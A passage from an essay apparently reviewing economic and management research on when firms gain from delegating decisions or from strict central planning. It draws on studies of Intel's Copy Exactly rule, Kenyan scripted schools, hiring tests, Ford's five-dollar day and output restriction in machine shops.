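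Better evidence is that most of the benefit came from letting plant managers decide about products and sales, rather than about hiring and investment. When demand collapses, a plant manager who deals with customers is likely to know something useful about what they will still buy, but he has no such advantage in judging whether the company can afford a new machine. Decentralized firms' productivity also held up better, though centralists might have expected these firms to put off painful savings. Their profits held up better too in the American data, but the international data on profits were inconclusive.

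The researchers' attempt to explain the growth of whole countries is much less convincing. They calculated that differences in decentralization account for an average of about 15 percent of the gap in growth between the United States and the other countries after the crisis, but for nearly all of the gap for France and Japan and almost none of it for Britain. Sweden was more decentralized than the United States, so it should have grown faster, but it grew more slowly.

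Bakonyi and Murakozy (2019) reached a similar conclusion about firms from a survey of more than 14,000 manufacturers in seven European countries. Firms whose sales fell further in the crisis tended to centralize, and those that centralized grew more slowly afterward, even after accounting for the size of the fall. The first finding seems to conflict with that of Aghion and colleagues, who found that firms in harder-hit markets were, if anything, more likely to decentralize. But Bakonyi and Murakozy measured the fall in a firm's own sales, which may result from bad management, while Aghion and colleagues measured the fall in its industry's exports, over which a single firm has little influence. If badly run firms tend both to centralize and to grow slowly, centralizing may not have done them much harm.

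### New technology and computers

The firms that decentralize are mostly the ones theory predicts. In *Technology, Information, and the Decentralization of the Firm* (2007), Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied French and British firms of the 1990s. They reasoned that headquarters can learn whether a new technology is worth adopting by watching similar firms try it. A firm near the technological frontier, or one whose competitors are all very different from it, has few similar firms to watch, so it has to depend more on what its own managers know. The study found that such firms were more likely to decentralize, as were young firms, which have little experience of their own to go on.

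This is evidence that firms respond to the value of local knowledge, but it doesn't show that decentralizing made any of them more productive. It also helps explain why the raw comparison is misleading, since a firm at the frontier may be highly productive for reasons unrelated to who makes its decisions.

In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt combined data on computers at about 300 large American firms with a survey about how people there worked. They asked about teams and about whether workers or managers decided the pace and method of work, two of the decisions that Taylor moved to the planning department. Firms with more computers tended to leave these decisions to workers and to employ more skilled people. Computers also seemed to contribute more to output in firms that organized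 work this way.

Computers could just as well have let managers specify and monitor each task more closely, as numerical control did in some large plants. In these firms, computers and decentralization seem to have worked better together, perhaps because workers who have the data themselves no longer need a manager to interpret it. But the firms chose both their computers and their organization, so the study can't rule out that well-managed firms were simply good at both.

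### Steel lines and car plants

Casey Ichniowski, Kathryn Shaw and Giovanna Prennushi avoided many of these difficulties by comparing factories that did almost the same thing. In *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity* (1997), they studied 36 steel finishing lines owned by 17 American companies. Each line treats coils of sheet steel at a largely fixed speed, so output depends mainly on uptime, the share of scheduled time in which the line runs. Workers affect uptime by preventing breakdowns and by restarting the line after one.

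At the traditional lines, workers had narrowly defined jobs, close supervision and pay that didn't depend much on results. The most innovative lines had problem-solving teams, flexible jobs, extensive training, careful hiring, incentive pay and a promise of job security. Their uptime was about seven percentage points higher than that of the traditional lines. Uptime also rose at lines that changed their practices during the study, so better equipment is a less likely explanation for the difference.

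Adopting a single practice did little to improve performance. A company that sets up a problem-solving team without training its members will get few solutions, and one that copies NUMMI's teams but not its promise of job security may not hear about the solutions the teams find.

John Paul MacDuffie's *Human Resource Bundles and Manufacturing Performance* (1995) found the same pattern in data from 62 car assembly plants around the world. Plants did best when they combined teams and workers' suggestions with training, pay linked to performance, and small stocks of parts. Small stocks make a problem urgent, as at NUMMI, and the other practices give workers the ability and a reason to solve it.

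If practices work only in combination, it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from letting workers make more decisions. The seven-point gain in uptime came from the whole package, including better pay and more careful hiring. A company that let workers make more decisions but copied none of the other practices might gain nothing, and the steel study suggests this would be true of many companies.

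### Experiments with authority

An experiment can separate the effect of granting authority from the effects of other traits of the organizations that choose to grant it. The best one took place in government offices in Punjab, Pakistan. Procurement officers there buy ordinary supplies such as paper, and a separate official, called a monitor, must approve each payment. Monitors exist partly to prevent corruption, but they can also delay a purchase by asking for more documents.

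In *The allocation of authority in organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) studied about 600 procurement officers. They gave some of them, chosen at random, cash to spend on their own authority and a list limiting the documents a monitor could demand. They offered others a bonus for getting good value. Autonomy alone reduced the prices officers paid by about 9 percent, with no loss of quality. The saving was larger where monitors habitually delayed approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect on average and reduced prices only under monitors who did not delay.

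Part of the officers' autonomy came from a written rule, the list of documents, which restricted the monitor rather than the officer. Counting rules would therefore be a misleading way to measure control, as with Adler's two kinds of bureaucracy. The result must also depend on how honest the officers were. If they had mostly wanted bribes, the same cash and list would have raised prices.

For *Does Management Matter?*, Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors sent consultants to randomly chosen plants belonging to large textile firms near Mumbai, India. The consultants introduced routines that at first look like the opposite of decentralization, such as recording defects and machine breakdowns, tracking yarn stocks, and meeting daily to discuss the results. Comparison plants got only a brief diagnosis. Productivity at the treated plants rose by 17 percent in the first year, through better quality,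 greater efficiency and smaller inventories. Within three years, the firms that got the full treatment had opened more plants.

Much of this resembled Taylor's approach, since outside experts studied the plant and told everyone what to write down. Yet the owners, who had tended to make even small decisions themselves, began leaving more of them to their plant managers. The central method seems to have made this possible, because daily figures on quality and output let the owners see how a manager was doing without watching him work. The experiment can't show how much of the 17 percent came from delegation, because the consultants didn't vary it separately. When members of the team returned nine years after the experiment began, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the comparison plants.

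A 12-month experiment at a Chinese retail chain with 111 stores provides a cleaner test of delegation. In the experiment, described in Wu and Liu's *The Value of Delegation in Hiring*, some store managers began hiring their own staff instead of leaving it to the personnel department at headquarters. The later version of the study, *The Trade-Offs of Letting Local Managers Make Hiring Decisions*, puts the gain in store sales at about 7 to 8 percent. Workers were more productive on average, but their productivity also varied more. Evidently, some managers knew what their store needed, while others chose worse than headquarters would have. That tradeoff is acceptable for a chain whose main goal is total sales, but it might not be for one that depends on every customer getting the same service.

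Uneven skill among local managers can be reason enough to centralize. Aguirregabiria and Guiton, in *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains*, studied how 634 store managers ordered stock. Managers facing similar conditions ordered quite differently, and in a simulation, central ordering cut costs by removing the effect of their uneven skill. A chain would have to weigh that saving against the value of what store managers learn about local demand before headquarters does.

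### Too many checklists

The most recent experiment involved people further down the hierarchy, at a large German bakery chain where many workers resented the checklists that managers used to monitor them. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Really Kneaded?*, asked workers and managers how much time each checklist took and how useful it was. The company then dropped two of the most time-consuming and least valued lists in a randomly chosen half of its stores. In those stores, sales rose, far fewer store managers quit, and measurable workplace problems did not increase.

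The increase in sales does not seem to come from people having more time to bake and sell. RFBerlin's *When Checklists Backfire*, the research institute's summary of the study, reports that workers did not appear to spend more time on production. On a scale from 1 to 7, however, their average rating of how much management trusted them rose from 5.2 to 5.5, and their commitment to the workplace rose from 4.8 to 5.1. These changes are small and probably do not account for the whole increase in sales.

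Before the draw, the researchers asked regional managers to predict which of their stores would benefit. All of the benefit came in the stores they picked. So the managers already knew where the checklists were doing harm, but the company had kept using them everywhere. This fits Hayek's argument that central planners lack knowledge held by people closer to the work. The result also counts against abolishing checklists in general, because the company removed the two that its staff thought least useful, and many stores still gained nothing.

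*Power to the personnel?* describes an experiment in India in which some managers could choose which employees to recognize for good work, while elsewhere the workers voted. Attendance rose by 11 percent where workers voted, and productivity rose by 6 percent where managers chose. But workers talked to one another less about work when the manager decided, and when they voted, some offered to share the reward in exchange for votes. This is one of the few experiments to give workers a decision of their own, though choosing who gets an award is very different from choosing how to do the job.

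### How far the results reach

A 9 percent saving on purchases or a 7 percent rise in sales is large for a change that costs almost nothing. Other organizations would probably gain less. Organizations are most likely to agree to such an experiment when they already suspect their controls are excessive, as the bakery did. Those whose approvals are quick and sensible have less to gain, as Bandiera and colleagues found with the monitors who did not delay.

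There is fairly strong evidence that moving a decision to someone better informed helps when approvals are slow, and reasonably good evidence that it helps when markets change fast. In both cases, the person must have little reason to abuse the freedom. There is no good evidence that decentralized firms do better in general. In the recession study, the most thorough of the surveys, they had no clear advantage outside the hard-hit markets.

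It is also much harder to draw conclusions about workers than about managers. A plant manager who picks his own products and a store manager who hires her own staff are planners in Taylor's sense, and giving them more authority takes it from other planners. Aghion and colleagues found that firms where plant managers passed more decisions on to production workers also held up better in the hard-hit markets. Along with the steel lines and the survey of firms with computers, this suggests that giving workers discretion can improve performance too. But workers in those firms usually also got training, teams or better tools, and none of these studies isolates the effect of letting a machinist choose his own speeds and feeds.

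## Where strict separation has succeeded

Most experiments on authority test what happens when an organization loosens its control, but researchers have also measured gains from tight control, in both chip factories and Kenyan classrooms. In *A Framework for the Comparative Analysis of Organizations* (1967), the sociologist Charles Perrow offered a way to predict where such gains should appear. He classified work by how often exceptions arise and by whether people can analyze them with a known method or must rely on experience and guesswork.

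A factory that makes standard bolts has few exceptions and established ways to handle them, so a planner can write the instructions in advance. Building heavy machinery to order produces many exceptions, but engineers can work through them with formulas and manuals, much as Taylor used slide rules for metal cutting. Fine glassmaking has few exceptions, but handling them takes a feel for the material. Research has many exceptions and no set method for handling them. *The short and glorious history of organizational theory* (Perrow, 1973) reported that, in studies of factories, hospitals and juvenile institutions, bureaucracy appeared to work best for routine operations and decentralization for nonroutine ones.

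### Picking orders in a warehouse

Picking goods at an Amazon warehouse is very routine work. In the robotic warehouses, machines bring shelves to the picker's station and a screen shows which item to take from which bin. She scans the item, puts it in a container and waits for the next. Software chooses the items and their order, and records how fast she works. If an item is missing, she reports it and moves on, and another employee sorts out the problem.

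Will Evans reported in *How Amazon Hid Its Safety Crisis* (Reveal, 2020) that pickers who had handled about 100 items an hour faced targets of up to 400 in robotic warehouses. Much of the increase presumably came from pickers not having to walk, but the arrangement also needs a central system to track where everything is, which no picker could do.

The speed harmed some workers. In company records that Evans obtained, serious injuries were over 50 percent more common at robotic warehouses than at conventional ones between 2016 and 2019. Amazon replied that it records injuries more thoroughly than other companies do, which might explain a gap between Amazon and its rivals but hardly one between its own warehouses. In 2024 the staff of a US Senate committee reported that an internal Amazon team had linked the pace of work to injuries and that executives had rejected the team's proposals. Amazon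 said the team's analysis was flawed.

### Hiring by test score

Even though every job applicant is different, a statistical method can do much of the analysis in hiring if the same traits keep predicting who will stay. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that adopted an online test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-center work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, using the answers that had best predicted success in the past. The firms badly wanted people who would stay, because the median worker who left had stayed only 99 days, and the first weeks were paid training.

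The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, which allowed a comparison between people hired with and without it. In the 2017 revision of the study, those hired with the test stayed just over 25 percent longer.

Managers could still overrule the test, and the researchers measured how often they did. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and a manager hires one green and one yellow. She has passed over two greens for the yellow, which counts as two violations. If she had hired both yellows, she would have passed over three greens for each, for the maximum of six violations. Her exception rate is two-sixths, or 33 percent. The average exception rate was 22 percent.

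Managers who overruled the test more often made hires who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with stays about 6 percent shorter. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those with more exceptions should have made better hires. Some applicants who were passed over got a job at the same location later. Those rated green who had lost out to a red stayed roughly 14 percent longer than the red did, and those rated yellow stayed roughly 12 percent longer. At the firms that shared data on output, the researchers found no sign that workers hired as exceptions made up for their shorter stays by working faster.

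The researchers couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where green applicants turned the job down, though the result held where green applicants were plentiful. More importantly, no firm in the study had to hire strictly by the test. The evidence suggests that many managers overruled the test too often, but banning all exceptions might still have prevented some good decisions.

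At the Chinese retail chain, by contrast, sales rose when store managers, who had to work with the people they chose, took over hiring from headquarters. The recruiters in Hoffman and colleagues' study generally did not supervise their hires, so they had less local knowledge and fewer chances to learn from their mistakes.

### Copy Exactly

A chip factory has plenty of exceptions, and engineers are slow to analyze them because so many steps affect one another. Even barometric pressure can matter. Intel used to let each new factory choose its own equipment and techniques, as long as the results matched those of the factory that had developed the process. When a process moved to a new factory, yields (the share of chips that work) would fall and then recover, a dip people at Intel called the "Intel U".

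Around 1991 Intel adopted a rule called Copy Exactly, which required each new factory to reproduce the development factory's machines, recipes and even the bends in its pipes. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a Stanford University transcript, the executive who imposed the rule called this "the McDonald's way" and recalled telling the 21 people at the meeting that they could vote but that he had 22 votes. He said the rule drove many employees nuts because they thought they should be free to adjust their own factories.

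Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, compared the last generation of chips that Intel launched without the rule with a later one launched under it. The earlier generation's yields dropped after the transfer from the development factory, while the later generation's continued along that factory's curve. Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, an engineer's account from inside Intel, also blamed uncontrolled engineering innovation for limiting the earlier generation's output. Two generations of chips differ in many ways, and the Intel Foundation helped fund Terwiesch and Xu's research. Still, the dip began with each factory's own changes and disappeared under the rule, which is fairly good evidence that those changes caused it.

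Terwiesch and Xu also built a model of when a freeze pays. A factory has a recipe and a stock of knowledge about how to carry it out. Practice adds to the knowledge, and each change to the recipe makes some of it obsolete:

knowledge = starting knowledge + a × (learning effort so far) − b × (changes so far)

Here a is how fast the factory learns and b is how disruptive a change is. Suppose a factory starts 100,000 chips a month, and each good one is worth $100. A new machine would save $2 per chip, or $200,000 a month, but would cut the yield from 80 to 70 percent for three months while engineers learned to run it. The factory would lose 30,000 good chips, worth $3 million, and would need 15 months of savings to make up the loss. If the chip will sell for only a year, the factory should keep the old machine, even if the new one is free.

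In the model, a freeze makes sense when the factory's staff understand little about the process at first, learning is difficult, demand grows steeply and the product has a short life. The freeze is also temporary. Intel let production engineers make changes once a factory had reached high yields at high volume.

Strict copying means a new factory has to buy machines that are already out of date. A marketing director at one supplier said Intel used some of the oldest equipment in the business. Most competitors knew about Intel's rule but preferred to keep changing their processes. One of them, AMD, gained market share with its K7 processor while Intel was struggling to raise yields on a new version of the Pentium, so strict copying was neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

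### Scripted lessons in Kenya

Bridge International Academies wrote lessons centrally for more than 400 private schools in Kenya. The teacher's tablet showed what to say and when to erase the blackboard, walk around the room or praise a pupil. The head of the school checked on teachers twice a day and had a script for observing them. Teaching ought to be a poor candidate for central planning by Perrow's two questions, because pupils get stuck in countless ways and teachers have no formula for helping each one.

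Gray-Lobe, Keats and colleagues (2022), in *Can Education be Standardized?*, measured the results using a lottery for 10,000 two-year scholarships to Bridge schools, for which more than 25,000 children had applied. Not every winner enrolled, so the researchers estimated the effect of attending from the difference that winning made. In two years at Bridge, primary pupils learned what would normally take 2.89 years, and pre-primary pupils what would take 3.48. Those gains are larger than in 99 percent of the large studies in an earlier review. The weakest pupils gained the most. The researchers found no sign that pupils had merely memorized more, and no significant difference on a test of divergent thinking, one part of creativity.

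The scripts' success is less surprising given what they replaced. Most of the primary pupils would otherwise have gone to public schools. Surveys had found Kenyan primary teachers absent from class at 47 percent of unannounced visits, and only 40 percent could show the minimum knowledge the job required. A script can improve on such teaching without being better than a good teacher's own plan. Bridge also had longer school days and averaged 20 pupils to a primary class, compared with 34 in public schools. The researchers roughly estimated that class size explains less than a fifth of the gain, but they could not separate the effect of the scripts from that of the monitoring.

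Bridge saved money in the way Babbage had described. Most of its primary teachers had no teaching certificate when hired. Their total compensation was between a fifth and a third of a public teacher's, and they worked longer hours, including Saturdays. Other private schools for similar families paid about the same. Teachers' unions and civil society groups objected to the pay, the school fees and the safety of the schools, and some critics doubted that the lessons followed the national curriculum. The World Bank's investment arm had put money into Bridge, and the investment arm's watchdog received complaints that included allegations of child sexual abuse. Another complaint concerned two pupils who had touched an electric wire hanging from a building next to a school, one of whom died. By 2022 the investment arm had withdrawn and Bridge had closed 293 of its 405 Kenyan schools.

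The learning gains do not resolve these objections, though most of them concern how Bridge ran its schools rather than scripting. By 2022 Bridge's parent company was working mainly with public schools, whose teachers kept their usual qualifications and pay. Gray-Lobe and colleagues did not test whether scripts work as well in those schools.

### Checklists

Surgeons and pilots use checklists, which might suggest that strict separation works even in highly skilled jobs. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes and colleagues reported on eight hospitals around the world that adopted a 19-item list. Surgical teams stopped to go through it before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients and complications from 11 to 7 percent. But the researchers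 compared the same hospitals before and after adopting the list, so other improvements may have contributed.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) found a much smaller improvement across 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations. Deaths went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, and chance could explain both changes. The hospitals had reported almost universal use, but a completed form doesn't show that the team stopped to talk. When Haugen and colleagues introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. The checklist can evidently help, but requiring hospitals to use it may achieve little.

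A surgical checklist mostly standardizes work without separating planning from execution. It prompts the team to confirm the patient's identity or check that someone has given the antibiotics, but the surgeon still plans the operation.

Pilots' checklists began in a similar way. After a new Boeing bomber crashed in 1935 because the crew had left its control surfaces locked, Army test pilots wrote their own list. Emergency checklists come closer to separation, because engineers decide the steps and their order in advance. But the crew still has to choose the right list and judge whether there is time for it. When geese disabled both engines of a US Airways jet over New York in 2009, the crew got through only about a third of a checklist written for engine failure at high altitude. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. American rules let a pilot break any flight rule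 as far as an emergency requires, which is the opposite of strict separation.

### Three further conditions

Perrow's questions fit the warehouse well, but they don't explain why scripts worked in Kenya or why Intel gained by forbidding its engineers to adjust their own factories. Three other conditions may help explain those two cases.

A planner needs results that are easy to measure. Bridge tested pupils up to seven times a year in each subject, and the firms in the hiring study only had to count the days until someone left. The danger is that planners may overlook results that are harder to measure. Amazon could time warehouse picking to the second, but a shoulder injury may take months to develop, and the worker bears much of the burden. Central planning tends to improve whatever the planner measures, so the planner has to measure the outcomes that matter, including slow ones such as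 injuries.

It also helps if the planner learns quickly from failures. When fine metal lines on Intel's chips caused problems during one transfer, engineers looked first at the few places where the factories differed, and within a week they had traced the problem to a typing error in a recipe. A hospital that adopts a checklist learns much more slowly. At Ontario's rates, a hospital with 1,000 operations a year could expect about seven deaths a year before the checklist and six or seven after it, so it would learn almost nothing from its own figures.

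Finally, central control is worth more when uncoordinated variation does a lot of harm. This best explains Copy Exactly, because when one factory made an improvement on its own, problems became harder to diagnose at every factory. But the condition doesn't seem to be necessary. A recruiter who ignores the test doesn't affect recruiters in other cities, yet following the test more closely would probably still have helped.

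### How strict they were

Intel's rule sounds the strictest, but it came with a large official channel for changes. Engineers proposed changes in "white papers", and Intel's review bodies went through more than 75 a week. *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces* (Fong, 1998) describes one of Fong's own proposals, which was to let furnaces load the next batch of wafers, the silicon disks that carry the chips, without waiting for a technician. A team with engineers from every factory chose the more cautious of two versions. A member of the change board then asked whether wafers would collect dust while they waited in the furnace's rack. Factories had used such racks for two generations without recording the answer, so Fong had to run a test. Another engineer worried about heat from the furnace, so he had to run a second. Both tests had good results, and the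 board approved the change for all the factories.

Each Intel factory therefore gave up the right to change the process on its own but kept a say in changes the factories made together. Its position was closer to that of a NUMMI team than to that of Taylor's machinist, although engineers rather than technicians had this say.

At Bridge, teachers departed from the script unofficially. In a survey by two teachers' union organizations, which opposed the company, 52 percent of its teachers said they always followed the lesson guides, and a third said they did so only "from time to time". The learning gains come from schools where many teachers didn't always follow the guides, and we can't tell from the study whether they were fixing bad lessons or skipping good ones. If they were fixing bad lessons, stricter enforcement would have lowered the scores, much as a work-to-rule lowers output.

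## Costs from worker motivation and costs from information flow

A Bridge teacher may skip part of her script because she is tired of it, in which case the school loses from her lack of motivation. Or she may skip it because she has noticed that half the class is lost, which the people who wrote the script couldn't see.

Two thought experiments help tell such cases apart. In the first, workers want what the planner wants and work equally hard under any arrangement. In the second, workers have their real motives, but planners instantly learn everything the workers know. A cost is motivational if it would disappear only in the first experiment, informational if it would disappear only in the second, and mixed if it would disappear in both.

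Some costs would remain even if every machinist were eager and the planner understood each problem as soon as he heard of it, because the planner runs out of time. Suppose one speed boss looks after 30 lathes, each lathe needs a decision from him every two hours, and each decision takes five minutes. He then faces 75 minutes of decisions every hour, so his backlog keeps growing. A second speed boss would clear the backlog, but the clerk who wrote the instruction card still wouldn't know that a forging is unusually hard.

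### Ford's turnover and the five-dollar day

Ford's experience in 1913 is the most famous evidence that workers dislike jobs that somebody else has planned down to the last movement. Raff and Summers (1986), in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*, give these figures:

| Year | Average workforce | People who left | Annual turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 13,623 | 50,448 | 370% |
| 1914 | 12,115 | 6,508 | 54% |
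| 1915 | 18,028 | 2,931 | 16% |

Most of those who left in 1913 just stopped coming to work. Of about 7,300 departures in March, 71 percent were "five-day men", whom the company counted as having quit after five days of unexplained absence. On an ordinary day, about a tenth of the workforce was absent.

In January 1914 Ford raised the minimum pay of eligible workers from about $2.34 to $5 a day and cut the working day from nine hours to eight. By October, daily absence had fallen from 10 to 2.5 percent. Workers had no more say in planning than before. One production foreman recalled that managers wanted twice as much work for twice the wages, so "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines". Because people stayed despite these conditions, the earlier turnover was a motivational cost, and higher pay could remove much of it.

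It is not clear that separating planning from execution caused Ford's high turnover. John R. Lee, Ford's personnel manager, investigated in the summer of 1913 and blamed long hours, low wages, bad housing, poor shop conditions and, perhaps most of all, the way foremen handled their men. He didn't list monotony or the lack of a say in the work, though some outside observers mentioned monotony. Turnover of 200 percent was common in Detroit at the time. In October 1913, Ford raised wages by 15 percent and took away foremen's power to fire people. An economic downturn may also explain up to half of the fall in turnover between 1913 and 1914.

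Turnover also cost Ford little. An engineering student who later worked there reported that most jobs took five to ten minutes to master. Raff and Summers put the cost of training a new worker at $30, a generous estimate, and calculated that lower turnover saved Ford about 16 cents per worker per day, only about 6 percent of the cost of the raise. They acknowledged that absences and quarrels with foremen could cost much more than training. Even so, the simple jobs that may have driven workers away also made them easy to replace, so an employer could tolerate a lot of unhappiness before it cost him much.

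They estimate that output per worker rose by 40 to 70 percent after the raise, but Ford was extending its moving assembly lines at about the same time. Raff himself came to doubt that higher output explains why Ford raised pay, and his *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* found theories of that kind implausible. Turnover and absence still fell after the raise, whatever Ford's reasons for it.

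### What makes a job motivating

*Motivation through the Design of Work* (1976), by the psychologists J. Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham, proposed a way to separate monotony from workers' lack of say in their work. They had people rate their jobs from 1 to 7 on five features: the variety of skills the job uses, whether it produces a whole piece of work, its importance to others, the worker's autonomy, and feedback from the work itself. They averaged the first three ratings and multiplied the result by the ratings for autonomy and feedback.

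Suppose a machinist's job averages 5 on the first three features and scores 6 for autonomy and 5 for feedback. Its total is 5 × 6 × 5 = 150. If his employer divides the work more finely and the average drops to 4, the total falls to 120. If instead a planning department takes over his decisions and autonomy drops to 2, the total falls to 50. On this theory, losing control over the work could reduce motivation much more than having narrower tasks.

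Hackman and Oldham tested the theory on 658 employees in 62 jobs. They found that job ratings correlated more strongly with satisfaction and self-reported motivation than with absence or performance. A 1987 review of nearly 200 studies by Yitzhak Fried and Gerald Ferris found much the same, and also that multiplying the ratings predicted no better than adding them. The example therefore probably exaggerates the effect of autonomy. Many of the studies also asked the same people about both their jobs and their feelings, and a contented worker may describe his job as freer than it is. This research is decent evidence that people like having some control over their work, but weak evidence that it makes them much more productive.

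### Holding back in the machine shop

People can stay in a job and still hold back effort. Donald Roy, who preceded Burawoy at the engine plant, ran a drill there for 11 months in 1944 and 1945 without telling the managers or his workmates that he was studying them. *Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique* (Roy, 2000), a French translation of a 1952 article, reports what he saw.

The plant guaranteed drill operators 85 cents an hour, and they could earn more by the piece. On well-paid jobs, they limited their earnings to about $1.25 an hour. Jack Starkey, an experienced operator, warned Roy that if he turned in $1.50 an hour, the company would retime the job the next day and halve the piece price. He said this had happened to two men who raced each other up to $1.65. On badly paid jobs, where a bonus seemed out of reach, the men took the guaranteed wage and worked slowly. Roy's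 own piecework earnings clustered around $1.30 and 45 cents an hour.

On jobs where he held to the limit, Roy was idle for an average of 1.39 hours of each eight-hour day over his last six months, and he could have produced 21 percent more. As he became more skilled, the idle time grew to about two hours.

Starkey and the men who shared his machine spent months making only two or three hinge parts an hour because they wanted a higher price for them. After two price increases, one of them, Al McCann, lost patience and ran the machine faster, and he was soon finishing a full day's quota in six hours. At that rate, he had been wasting three and a half hours of every eight, which a willing worker would not have done.

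Roy measured mostly his own output in a single wartime shop. Workers there could not easily leave, so they may have held back more than workers who could quit, as many did at Ford. Roy also pointed out that fear of a price cut was only the reason the men gave. Proving that the fear caused the restriction would require removing it and seeing whether output rose.

### Operators who fixed their own machines

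The best evidence for an informational cost comes from factories with computer-controlled machines. In *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*, Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990) followed assembly-machine operators as they changed from leaving faults to engineers (specialist control) to dealing with most faults themselves (operator control). Downtime fell, especially on machines with more variable problems, where Perrow would have expected central planning to do worst.

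The operators also enjoyed their work more and felt less pressure, so they might just have been trying harder. Members of the same group later re-examined the downtime records to see what had caused the improvement. Operators might have saved time by not waiting for an engineer, or they might have learned to prevent faults.

If a machine stops ten times in a shift, with eight minutes of waiting for an engineer and four of repair each time, it loses 120 minutes. If operators make the same repairs without waiting, each stoppage lasts only four minutes and the machine loses 40. If operators instead learn to prevent half the faults but still have to wait for an engineer to repair the others, the machine stops only five times and loses 60 minutes.

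The improvement came mainly from fewer stoppages, which suggests that learning mattered more than effort. A keener operator who knew nothing new would mostly get to a stopped machine sooner, whereas preventing a fault requires knowing what leads up to it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a keener operator might also prevent stoppages by cleaning the machine more carefully. The operators had also received training in basic maintenance, so some of the gain may have come from the training rather than the authority to use it.

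The result also shows an informational cost that the second thought experiment leaves out. Even an engineer who knew everything the operators knew under specialist control might not have known how to prevent these faults. He saw the machine after it stopped, while the operator saw the minutes before but didn't find out what had been wrong. When the same person watched the machine and repaired it, he could connect what he had seen to the fault he found. Separating the two jobs had kept anyone from acquiring this knowledge, so the planner could not have collected it from the operators.

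Giving workers more authority may not be enough to improve their performance. *Realizing the potential of empowerment* (2001) describes operators of complex equipment who were given more responsibility for faults but whose performance did not rise as expected. The researchers concluded that the operators lacked suitable feedback, and designed a system to give them prompt, specific information about faults they could correct. If responsibility had worked mainly by making people try harder, performance should have risen without this information. The evidence comes from only one workplace, and the researchers arrived at their explanation after seeing the results, but it fits the downtime records.

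Evidence from whole companies is harder to interpret. *Integrated manufacturing, empowerment, and company performance* studied 80 manufacturers and found that those offering richer jobs and more training performed better later, even after accounting for earlier performance. Richer jobs may make people more motivated, while training gives them knowledge, so the better performance could come from either or both.

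### Knowledge that workers hide

Workers at Roy's plant deliberately misled the planners. Managers watched how fast a new job went before they set its price. McCann, who was setting up machines at the time, started Roy on one such job with the drill running slowly and warned him that going too fast would get him a bad price. The operator at the next machine thought even this pace was too fast.

Roy made 64 pieces that day, or eight an hour. The next day, with a price set, he made 150 in seven and a half hours, or 20 an hour. The time-study men were only partly fooled. According to Roy's partner on the day shift, they had set the price so that a worker would earn $1.20 an hour by making about 15 pieces an hour. That was still well below what Roy could do.

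The planners didn't learn how fast the job could go because the workers deliberately went slowly. Willing workers would have shown them, and if the planners had already known, the workers would have gained nothing by going slowly. Either change would have removed the cost, so it comes from both motivation and information flow.

Timing workers with a stopwatch does little to stop them hiding what they know, because they fear the planner will use the result to cut rates or jobs. Taylor's permanent rates and NUMMI's promise of job security address that fear. But workers also hide knowledge where there is no planning department, as Midvale's machinists did when they still chose their own speeds. Separation can make the concealment more harmful, because planners then build false times into the whole shop's schedule.

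### Pajama makers who discussed the change

*Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948), by Lester Coch and John French, reports the classic experiment on giving workers a say in changes to their jobs. At the Harwood pajama factory in Virginia, piecework sewers and pressers often slowed down or quit when managers changed their work. Coch, who worked for the company, and French, a psychologist, had managers introduce similar changes in three ways. The managers explained the change to a group of 18 without consulting them. A group of 13 chose representatives to help design the new job, and everyone helped in two smaller groups, of seven and eight.

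The group that had no say stayed at around 50 units an hour, compared with a standard of 60. Within 40 days, 17 percent of its members quit, while nobody in the other groups did. The groups in which everyone took part recovered fastest and ended up about 14 percent above their old output. When the remaining members of the first group later took part in planning another change, they recovered quickly too.

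Coch and French were mainly interested in resistance, and taking part may well have made the women more willing, but it may also have improved the jobs. In the groups where everyone took part, suggestions came so fast that the stenographer had trouble writing them down. The experiment can't separate these effects, because the same meetings produced both the suggestions and the goodwill.

Later researchers questioned whether participation had mattered as much as it seemed. The groups were small, and Coch and French had not assigned people to them at random. French and two colleagues tested participation again in a Norwegian footwear factory and reported in 1960 that it had made no difference to output. In 1981 Carla Bartlem and Edwin Locke argued that the Harwood groups had also differed in training and in how fair the new piece rates seemed. Participation could work partly through fairness,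 since a worker who has helped time a job may trust the rate more. But an employer might also win that trust without letting her plan anything.

### When both sides know the same things

Workers may lack enthusiasm for a plan because they think it is wrong. In *The Limits of Authority*, Van den Steen (2007) studied a principal and an agent who openly disagree, each thinking their own decision is better, even though neither is hiding anything. If effort produces results only when the decision is right, the agent will work harder on his own plan than on the principal's.

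Suppose a manager thinks her method has a 70 percent chance of working and the machinist's has a 50 percent chance. The machinist thinks his own method has an 80 percent chance and hers 40 percent. Let his effort equal his estimate for the method he uses, and let output equal effort if the method works and zero if it doesn't. By the manager's estimates, expected output is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 if she imposes her method and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 if she lets him use his, so she should let him use his even though she thinks it is less likely to work.

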